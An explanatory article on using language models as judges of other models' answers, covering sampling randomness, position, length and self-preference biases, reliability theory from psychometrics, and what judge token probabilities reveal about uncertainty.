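# Uncertainty in evaluation by language models: the judge's reliability as a source of error separate from its bias and from the quality of the answers

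## How one language model grades another, and where the grade can go wrong

LLM-as-a-judge means having one large language model (LLM) grade what another has written. Researchers use it mostly for open-ended work, such as explanations or advice, where a program cannot compare the answer with a key. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive, and a benchmark may need thousands of grades. The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

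The use of language models as judges spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge model. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human judgments.

Public rankings also depend on judges. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes an index of model ability that combines nine evaluations. Language models do some or all of the grading in five of them, which carry 60% of the weight. A new judge can therefore change a published score, though not necessarily by much. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models on three evaluations and updated a fourth. Most models'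 scores changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points, on an index whose leader scored 63. But in at least two of those three evaluations, the judge only checks whether an answer matches a known correct one, which leaves little room for opinion.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge is the model that grades the answer (some papers call it the "evaluator"). The candidate is the model that wrote the answer, and an item is a single question or task in a benchmark. The experimenter gets a grade by sending the judge a prompt containing the item, the candidate's answer and some criteria.

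Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" Candidate A answers, "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it." Candidate B explains that freezing locks the water molecules into an open lattice, which takes up about 9% more room, and adds that the same expansion can crack a full bottle in a freezer. Both answers are correct, but B explains more and strays a little from the question.

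In pointwise scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. It might give answer A a 7 out of 10 and, in a separate call, give answer B an 8. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives both answers together and returns "A", "B" or a tie. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 judgements per item, while pointwise scoring takes 20, but Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences if the judge model changes.

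The prompt can also include a correct answer for reference. This can help even when the judge is able to solve the problem itself, because a wrong answer can still mislead it. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

Four benchmarks recur in research on judges. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing and maths. In Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions drawn from four older collections (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, *PRIMEAPE*, 2026). Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from crowdsourced conversations to tell strong models apart.

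### Why the verdict could have been another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

When the judge reaches the score for A's answer, it might assign a probability of 55% to "7", 30% to "8" and 15% to "6". If the software samples, it draws a token at random with those probabilities, so 100 runs would give roughly 55 sevens, 30 eights and 15 sixes. If it uses greedy decoding, it picks the most probable token, so every run gives a 7.

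Temperature is the setting that moves between these cases. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Low temperatures concentrate the draws on the favourite, and high ones spread them out:

| Temperature | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 73% | 22% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% | 30% |
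| 2 | 23% | 44% | 33% |

Greedy decoding makes the score of 7 repeatable but no better supported, because the model still assigns 45% of the probability to other scores. Many judges write an explanation before giving a score. In those cases chance enters earlier, because one different word near the start can change the rest of the explanation and then the score.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output in practice either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) cites three causes: request batching by providers, quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and floating-point rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks. Users cannot set the temperature to 0 on some recent models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting.

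Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the same pairwise prompts twice to five judge models from 2026. On a varied set of user questions, between about 2% and 9% of the verdicts changed. A benchmark that collects each verdict only once records whichever one that run produced. Artificial Analysis has a panel of three judges for its office-work tasks, but a single judge from the panel decides each verdict.

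All of this also applies to the candidate. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at temperature 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value, so the answer that reaches the judge is one of many the model could have given. Zheng and colleagues used this variation to produce pairs of similar answers for an experiment, asking GPT-3.5 the same question twice at temperature 0.7.

### Four things behind one grade

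We hope candidate A's 7 out of 10 partly reflects the quality of the answer, meaning how well it meets the criteria. In this example, a panel of physics teachers would give the answer an 8 after careful discussion.

With the odds above, the judge's average over many runs is 7.15, which is 0.85 below the teachers' score. This gap is judge bias, meaning error that stays in the same direction when the grading is repeated, so running the judge another thousand times would not close it.

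The individual scores vary around that average, between 6 and 8. This is evaluation uncertainty, the spread of verdicts the judge could have given on the same answer. Averaging several runs reduces its effect.

Response uncertainty comes from variation in the candidate's answers. If asked again, A might have written that ice floats because cold things rise. That is false, and a 2 would be a reasonable grade for it. Re-grading A's first answer, however many times, would not show that A could also give this one.

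*An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the judge's uncertainty and the candidate models' uncertainty with a request for a unique trait of the raccoon. One candidate describes the animal's masked face. The other writes that a raccoon can open and close its eyes while they are closed. On a scale from 0 to 9, the judge gives the first answer a 7, with a token probability of 70%, and the second a 6, with 66%. In a direct comparison, it picks the first with a probability of 89%. The candidates gave the words in their own answers average probabilities of 88% and 69%, respectively. The judge was almost as confident in its score for the nonsensical answer as in its score for the sensible one. Its token probability measures how firmly it settled on a score, even when that score is a bad one.

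Pairwise comparison shows even more plainly that a judge's bias is separate from its uncertainty. Suppose that with A's answer first, the judge's probabilities are 70% for A, 25% for B and 5% for a tie, and that with B's answer first they are 45%, 50% and 5%. Under greedy decoding the judge picks A every time in the first order and B every time in the second, so anyone who tested only one order would see identical verdicts and miss the position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring one position.

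### The biases researchers already know

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The newest judges are much less affected by order. In tests of 2026 models by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 21 and 37 more for two older models. Mikhailov and colleagues still found a bias towards the first answer in their tests of twelve judges from 2024 and 2025.

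Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better, and the evidence for it conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of their 2026 judges too often rejected it. These tests measure slightly different things. A naturally longer answer usually says more, while padding adds only words, so a judge could favour the first and mark down the second. That would not explain the near-zero correlations, though, and length may matter under some prompts and not others.

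Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven. Models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this preference.

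Two of the judges show why favouritism should be measured with the answer held fixed. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rivals. That figure alone would exaggerate its favouritism, because the panel as a whole also put Opus first. Opus placed its answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of rivals, yet still placed them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. The study used other models' rankings as its standard because the physicians' own review was not complete.

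*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know the source of what they scored. The judges scored selections instead of written text, which removed writing style as a factor. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly compared with their blind test. Judges may respond to a familiar style, which written answers carry and bare selections do not. That would explain both blind results, but why the labels had opposite effects in the two studies remains unexplained.

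### The gap in this research

Researchers have studied all three biases extensively. Xie and colleagues observed in 2025 that there had been substantial work on bias and on whether judges agree with people, but little on whether judges are stable. Yagubyan likewise treats whether a judge gives the same verdict twice on the same answers as a separate question.

Failing to check how often a judge changes its verdict on an identical prompt also distorts the study of bias. Suppose a judge changes 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers swap places, and 9 of 100 when the experimenter resends the same prompt. Only about 6 of the 15 changes are then due to the order. Lukassen and colleagues made this subtraction when they compared ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Decision models hardly ever change a verdict on a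 repeat. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language-model judge in eight of eleven bias tests by the raw share of changed verdicts, but in only three after chance changes were subtracted.

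## Why reliability, bias and answer quality are different quantities

In the ice example, the physics teachers settled on an 8 and the judge's scores averaged 7.15. A little algebra shows how much of the judge's error comes from bias and how much from chance. Write a single score X as

X = q + b + e

where q is the quality of the answer, b is the judge's bias on it, and e is a random error that averages zero over many runs. The mean squared error, a standard measure of how far scores fall from the truth, is then

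E[(X − q)²] = E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + σ²

Here E means the average over many runs, and σ² is the variance of the random error e, which is its average squared size. The middle term averages zero because e does.

For the ice answer, b is −0.85, so b² is 0.72, and σ² is 0.43. Their sum is 1.15, and its square root, 1.07 points, is the judge's typical error. Averaging ten runs divides the variance by ten but does not change the bias, so the typical error only falls to 0.87.

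Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variance but fixes the score at 7, so the bias grows from 0.85 to 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". For a single score, temperature 0 is still slightly better here, with an error of 1 against 1.07 for sampling. With ten runs, it is better to sample and average the scores.

### When a biased judge beats a noisy one

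Suppose judge A is always 0.3 points too lenient, with a random error of 0.1 (the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance). Judge B has no bias but a random error of 1.0. If the random errors on different items are independent, the typical errors are:

| What the scores are for | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Grading one answer | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| A candidate's average over 11 items | 0.30 | 0.30 |
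| A candidate's average over 100 items | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The gap between two candidates over 100 items | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Judge A's error is much smaller than the other judge's on one item, but three times as large over a hundred. In the last row, which compares two candidates, A is better again, because its leniency adds the same 0.3 points to both scores and cancels out of the gap between them. A is therefore the better judge for ranking candidates, whatever the number of items.

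Judge A's leniency cancels out of the gap between two systems' scores only if A is equally lenient to both. If A favors its own answers, the measured gap includes that preference, and scoring more items only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Averaging over more runs or more items reduces judge B's error. Correcting judge A's error requires something else, such as human grades that reveal the 0.3-point bias, or a change to the test that cancels it, as swapping the order of two answers does for position bias.

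Whether an error counts as bias also depends on what the experimenter repeats. A judge might score one answer too high on every run and another too low on every run. Re-running the judge wouldn't reveal either error, but such errors would largely cancel across a large benchmark. Separating these answer-specific errors from the judge's overall bias takes an experiment that varies items, answers and judges together.

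### The reliability coefficient

Psychologists have worked on this problem for more than a century. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates the theory to 1904, when Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error. Spearman had noticed that repeated measurements of a person's mental ability varied. He distinguished "regular" errors from "accidental" ones and said his correction applied only to the accidental kind.

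The theory that grew out of this work starts from the equation X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T is the "true score" and E is the error. The name "true score" is misleading because T includes the judge's bias. Most treatments define T as the average score over repetitions of the measurement, which forces the error to average zero (Brennan, 2021). In the notation above, T is q + b. If a judge is always 0.3 points too lenient, the "true score" includes the extra 0.3.

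Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, writes it as

reliability = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))

Reliability runs from 0, when the scores are all noise, to 1, when they contain no noise. Because true-score variance appears in the formula, reliability depends on both the judge and the set of answers. Judge B, for example, has a random error of 1.0. If the answers differ widely in quality, with a standard deviation of 2, B's reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If they are close in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Lewis warns against applying a reliability coefficient from one population to another with a different spread. A judge that looks reliable on a mixture of weak and strong models may be of little use for telling the best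 few apart.

Reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores that have the same true scores and independent, equally large errors. The obvious way to estimate it for a language-model judge is to run the judge twice. Truman Kelley, another of the theory's founders, objected to doing this with people because they remember their first answers and repeat their mistakes (Traub recounts the dispute). Separate calls to a language model share no memory, so this objection mostly doesn't apply. But both runs share the prompt, so any error its wording causes will appear in both and count as part of the true score.

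The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k such runs, where r is the reliability of one:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten runs would lift judge B from 0.20 to 0.71 on the closely matched answers.

### What reliability limits

Noise limits how strongly scores can correlate with anything else. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* shows that the observed correlation between two measures equals the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Judge B's single scores on the closely matched answers can therefore have a correlation with quality of at most √0.20, or about 0.45.

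Human graders are noisy too. If a judge's grades have a reliability of 0.8 and the human grades have a reliability of 0.5, the two will correlate at only 0.63 even when their true scores agree perfectly. A modest correlation with human grades is therefore weak evidence that a judge is wrong. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that more observations, in this case more graded answers, do not remove this loss of correlation.

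Spearman used the rule in reverse to estimate what a correlation would be without noise. This raised Karl Pearson's figure for the resemblance between siblings in mental ability from 0.5 to 0.8. Pearson was furious, and replied that the formula had to be wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. According to Traub, Spearman attributed such cases to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1. Such error can make corrected figures from small samples misleading.

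Schroeder and Wood-Doughty note that a model can be reliable and consistently wrong. A bias can even raise the reliability coefficient. If answer quality and the judge's random error each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge's reliability is 0.50 and its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. If the judge also rewards length, and this effect is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 1, reliability rises to 0.83 while the correlation with quality drops to 0.41. Reliability rises because the effect is the same each time the judge scores an answer, so it counts as true score.

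In psychology, validity is whether a test measures what it should. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places it on a continuum with reliability. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running the same prompt twice on a language model judge is about as close to the reliability end as a comparison can be.

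In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 but correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Noise in the word test, whose reliability was 0.28, explains part of this low correlation, but Spearman's correction for unreliability raises it only to about 0.27. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The children seem to have been mostly rating how much they liked each other, or something equally general. A judge model that scores an answer separately for accuracy, clarity and depth could easily be rating one general impression too.

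*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between reliability and validity in judge models. The researchers ran seven models at temperature 0 with slightly altered prompts (typos, extra line breaks, synonyms) and fitted a statistical model that estimates an underlying quality for each output. When the judges rated images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest range in the study, yet the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. On text, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5. The image judges also reacted more strongly to the altered prompts than the text judges did, so their high reliability coefficients don't capture all of their inconsistency.

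Low agreement between a judge model and people doesn't show which of them is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered what to do when no available standard is fully adequate, as is usually the case with open-ended answers. They gave the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted over touch because it gave steadier readings and fitted a theory of heat. People could in principle come to trust a judge model over its human graders in the same way. But steadiness alone wouldn't justify that trust, and the image judges had little else in their favour.

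### Where random mistakes stop averaging out

So far, the random error has averaged zero around q + b, and b has been a separate quantity. When verdicts are only "correct" or "incorrect", random error and bias are no longer separate. The Personality Project gives the sexing of chicks as a classic example. A male chick can only be misclassified as female, so errors do not average zero around the truth. Similarly, a judge that errs can only rate a correct answer too low or a wrong answer too high.

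Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a candidate's true accuracy is θ, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the expected score as

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The first part is the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the wrong answers that it lets through. Rearranging gives

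p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

J is Youden's J, a measure of the quality of a diagnostic test. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

A judge that is right 90% of the time on correct and wrong answers alike has a J of 0.8. It will give a candidate with a true accuracy of 70% a score of 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% a score of 58%. The judge favours neither candidate, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8. Any gap shrinks to J times its true size. If the two candidates answer separate sets of questions, detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.6 times as many items as it would with a perfect judge.

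Whether repetition helps depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose the judge errs independently on each run. Averaging a hundred verdicts on every answer leaves the benchmark score at 66%, because correct answers will average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. Taking the majority verdict from three runs per answer, however, cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if the judge gets the same 10% of answers wrong every time, voting changes nothing. Running the benchmark once gives an expected score of 66% in either case, so that score alone can't be used to tell an unreliable judge from a consistently mistaken one.

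Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the candidates as long as the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. But if the 60% candidate writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it scores 69%, ahead of the better candidate's 66%.

Fiedler found differences of this kind with two candidates, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 and 0.53, respectively. Both judges did worse on Gemma 3's answers, so a family tie between judge and candidate can't be the whole explanation. On maths, the differences in J were small enough to be chance, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts still ranked the candidates in the wrong order, with a gap of 4.6 points when their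 true accuracies were 0.3 points apart.

With enough human labels, a researcher can estimate q1 and q0 and undo the distortion. Many benchmarks have no such labels.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked what can be learned from the judge's scores without any labels. They separate sampling variability, which shrinks as the benchmark grows, from ignorance of how good the judge is, which remains however large the benchmark. A standard confidence interval covers only sampling variability, so it is computed as if the judge were perfect.

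For two-level scores, they prove that enough data will reveal the true ranking, even if the judge's error rates are unknown, as long as those rates are the same for every candidate (they call this constancy) and the judge does better than chance. This follows from the formula for p, because when J is positive and the same for all candidates, a higher θ always means a higher p. The ranking is also recoverable if judges treat their own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges and four candidates.

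With three or more levels, the guarantee fails even under constancy. Suppose two candidates, C and D, each write 100 answers, which the judge scores from 1 to 3. C gets 20 ones, 60 twos and 20 threes, while D gets 40, 20 and 40, so both average 2.0. Suppose also that the judge is always right about poor and good answers but misgrades a fifth of the middling ones. C must then have written 75 middling answers, of which 60 got a 2 and 15 were misgraded. Those 15 are among C's threes if the judge promotes the answers it misgrades, and among C's ones if it demotes them.

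| What the judge does | C: poor, middling, good | C's true average | D: poor, middling, good | D's true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fifth of middling answers | 20, 75, 5 | 1.85 | 40, 25, 35 | 1.95 |
| Demotes a fifth of middling answers | 5, 75, 20 | 2.15 | 35, 25, 40 | 2.05 |

D is better in the first case and C in the second, but the judge gives the same scores in both. Even a million answers in the same proportions wouldn't show which is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't, in general, remove the problem either. Some rankings are still safe in practice. If one candidate gets nearly all ones and another nearly all threes, no plausible judge could have reversed their order.

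The two-level result assumes that the answers themselves come in only two grades, so it doesn't justify using pass/fail grading everywhere. If some passes are borderline, the judge will reject more of the passes from a candidate that has many borderline ones, and the judge's error rates will differ between candidates. Coarse scales can also lower reliability. When Choi and colleagues moved from a three-point to a five-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue, the range of reliability across the seven models rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

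Vossler and colleagues then tried five datasets. GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro have answers that are correct or incorrect. MT-Bench and SummEval (summaries of news articles) have human ratings, and Omni-MATH has olympiad problems. On all but SummEval, the judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which the team chose because they were imperfect. Their Bayesian method starts from assumptions about the judges' error rates and calculates which rankings fit the scores. They relaxed the constancy assumption step by step and measured how closely each new ranking matched the original.

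Another check was how often a 95% interval for a candidate's rank contained the true rank. The usual method for computing such an interval, the bootstrap, resamples the questions, so it captures only sampling variability.

| Dataset | Levels | Match with original ranking after relaxing constancy | True rank inside interval: bootstrap | True rank inside interval: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | above 0.95 | 56% | 89% |
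| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 0.77 | 47% | 100% |
| MT-Bench | 5 | above 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| SummEval | 5 | above 0.95 | 73% | 92% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.86 | 37% | 74% |

The number of levels predicted poorly which rankings would be stable. Both five-level rankings were stable, and the least stable ranking was on two-level MMLU-Pro. The spread between candidates seems to matter more. MT-Bench's candidates ranged from Alpaca 13B to GPT-4, while Omni-MATH's were close together.

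The Bayesian intervals did better mainly because they were wider. The rankings improved little, and on GPQA the simple average of the judges' scores tracked the truth slightly better than the Bayesian method did (0.922 against 0.916). Omni-MATH is a weaker test than the others because its "true" scores came from judge models that had seen a reference solution.

The method depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Vossler and colleagues tried two other ways of describing the judges' likely errors. One produced a GPQA ranking that correlated at −0.56 with the true ranking, and the other produced an MMLU-Pro ranking that correlated at −0.89, almost the reverse of the true order. The version that worked assumes from the start that no judge tends to give better answers lower scores. That assumption is reasonable for most judges, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

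## What the judge's own token probabilities show

When a judge states its score before writing anything else, the probability of the score token shows, without extra runs, how likely the judge was to give a different score.

Xie and colleagues used this idea to measure uncertainty in nine judges. They defined evaluation confidence as the probability of the token that states the verdict, such as "7" or "Tie", and response confidence as the average probability of all the tokens in the candidate's answer. Both are proxies that are high when uncertainty is low. The models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use these measures.

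### The study of nine judges

Six of the judges were general-purpose models. The other three, PandaLM 7B and two sizes of Prometheus 2, were trained specifically for judging. The items were the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench and the 170 instructions of the PandaLM test set, which covers less familiar tasks. Each general-purpose judge scored Llama 2 7B's answers from 0 to 9 and compared them with Llama 2 13B's answers, seeing every pair in both orders. Xie and colleagues set the temperature to 0 or used greedy decoding.

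The default prompt asked for the verdict first and a short explanation afterwards. A second prompt reversed this order, which is a form of chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers). On MT-Bench, the average evaluation confidence was:

| Judge | Score, verdict first | Score, reasoning first | Comparison, verdict first | Comparison, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
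| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.940 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.605 | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.990 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.629 | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.644 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.988 |
| Average | 0.654 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.972 |

(The published table gives 0.886 as the average for scores with reasoning first, but the rows don't produce that figure.)

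When the verdict came first, judges were more confident comparing two answers (0.797) than scoring one (0.654). Xie and colleagues suggest that a second answer gives the judge some context. But a judge chooses from ten scores when scoring and only three verdicts when comparing, so guessing would give a confidence of 0.10 for scoring and 0.33 for comparing. Rescaling both averages so that guessing counts as 0 and certainty as 1 gives 0.62 for scoring and 0.70 for comparing, which cuts the gap from 0.14 to 0.08.

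GPT-4o was the least confident judge in both settings, although it was a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xie and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't guarantee stable judging. That may be true, but the probability of one exact score is a poor measure of stability. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 6, 7 and 8 has a confidence of 0.33, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If it instead gave 70% to a 9 and 30% to a 2, its confidence would rise to 0.70, but the standard deviation would also rise, to 3.2 points.

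Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of the whole probability distribution over scores instead. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, the standard deviation averaged about 0.9 points. They used a later version of GPT-4o and different answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, much of GPT-4o's low confidence could come from probability being split between neighbouring scores.

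### Comparing the judge's confidence with the candidate's

Xie and colleagues also conclude that evaluation uncertainty is more pronounced than response uncertainty. Between MT-Bench and the PandaLM test set, a judge's evaluation confidence changed by 0.042 on average for scores and 0.053 for comparisons. Response confidence, measured on six small candidate models, changed by only 0.014 and was higher, at about 0.87 on both datasets.

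The comparison doesn't support this, because the judge's confidence describes a single decision, while response confidence is an average over a whole text. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. Grammar or the preceding words largely determine 95 of them, and each of these has a probability of 0.99. At the other five, where the candidate chooses what to claim, the probability is 0.4. Response confidence is then 0.96, which looks far more certain than a judge at 0.65. Yet the candidate would make the same five choices again only about 1% of the time. Some of the alternatives might be harmless rewordings and others might be false, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

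Response confidence should also move less than the judge's confidence, whatever the datasets are like, because it is already averaged within each answer. If one judge's confidence varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.25, its averages over 80 items and 170 other items would typically differ by about 0.03 through chance alone, which is most of the 0.042 that Xie and colleagues observed. Finding out which source of uncertainty is larger requires measuring both in the same units, such as points on the final score, by running the candidate and the judge repeatedly.

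### Confidence after reasoning

Writing the reasoning before the verdict raised the confidence of all six general-purpose judges in both settings and reduced ties for five of them. GPT-4o called a tie on 53.5 of the 80 MT-Bench comparisons with the verdict first (an average over the two orders) and on 13 with the reasoning first. Having the judge write its own reference answer first helped less consistently and lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence in comparisons from 0.848 to 0.802. Xie and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning reduces ambiguity and therefore evaluation uncertainty.

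Among the specialist judges, too, confidence was higher in those that explained before giving a verdict. Prometheus 2 always writes feedback first, and its two versions had confidences of 0.990 and 0.967 in comparisons, close to the 0.972 average for general-purpose judges that reasoned first. PandaLM gives its verdict first, and its confidence was 0.596, well below the 0.797 average for general-purpose judges that did the same. Training a model to judge therefore doesn't seem to raise its confidence by itself, but having it explain before its verdict does.

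The order of writing may also explain why Prometheus 2's average scores rose more between MT-Bench and the PandaLM test set than those of the general-purpose judges. Prometheus 2's rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points, against 0.6 for the general-purpose judges, which Xie and colleagues took as a sign that specialists are more sensitive to the data. But the 0.6 comes from the verdict-first prompt. When the general-purpose judges reasoned first, as Prometheus 2 does, their scores rose by an average of 1.05 points.

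Higher confidence after reasoning doesn't mean the verdict would be more repeatable, because another run could produce different reasoning. Suppose a judge grading the ice answer writes one of two explanations. In 60% of runs, the explanation focuses on the answer's correctness, and the judge gives an 8 with a probability of 98%. In the other 40%, it focuses on the missing detail, and the judge gives a 6 with a probability of 98%. In both cases, the remaining 2% goes to a 7. Evaluation confidence is 0.98 in every run, but two runs agree on the score only half the time.

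The variance of the scores splits into two parts:

Var(score) = E[Var(score | reasoning)] + Var(E[score | reasoning])

The first part is the variation in the score that remains after the judge has written its reasoning, and the second is the variation in the score from one piece of reasoning to another. In the example they are 0.02 and 0.92. Token probabilities from a single run reflect only the first part, about 2% of the total.

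Wang and colleagues call the effect sharpening, because the judge commits to one line of reasoning and the initial spread disappears. For GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench, reasoning before scoring cut the standard deviation from about 0.9 points to 0.3. But when the team used the mean of the distribution as the judge's score, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 tests. When judges had to name the better answer instead, reasoning usually helped, and it helped some small models a great deal. Confidence tended to rise whether or not accuracy improved. The experiment used one piece of reasoning per judgement, so it can't show how much of the lost spread would return over many runs.

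The probability of the verdict token can be almost useless as a measure of uncertainty in newer judges. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking judges that read evidence and return a verdict of supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the verdict it returned always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of those responses, the judge chose "supported" or "refuted" although the benchmark labelled the evidence as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the token only repeats a decision the judge has already made in its reasoning.

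The 279 verdicts were much less certain than those probabilities suggest. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service, with identical prompts and greedy decoding, 22% of the verdicts changed.

In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found much the same with GPT-4.1 mini. On three public datasets, more than 99% of its verdicts had a probability above 0.999. They attribute this to the judge replying in JSON, a structured format of named fields. However, the judge also wrote a step-by-step analysis, so the cause may be the one Xu identifies. The probabilities from three Qwen 3.5 judges varied more, but in four of six tests they were higher on average for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

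### High confidence and self-preference

Llama 2 70B stands out in the table, with a confidence of 0.953 when scoring Llama 2 7B. It also gave the highest average score, 7.9. The other five judges averaged 0.59 for confidence and 6.2 for the score. Xie and colleagues suspect self-preference, since the two Llama 2 models share training data and style. This would fit later research, summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it.

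If familiarity raises both a judge's score and its confidence, high confidence can be a sign of bias. Anyone who discarded low-confidence scores as unreliable would keep the inflated ones.

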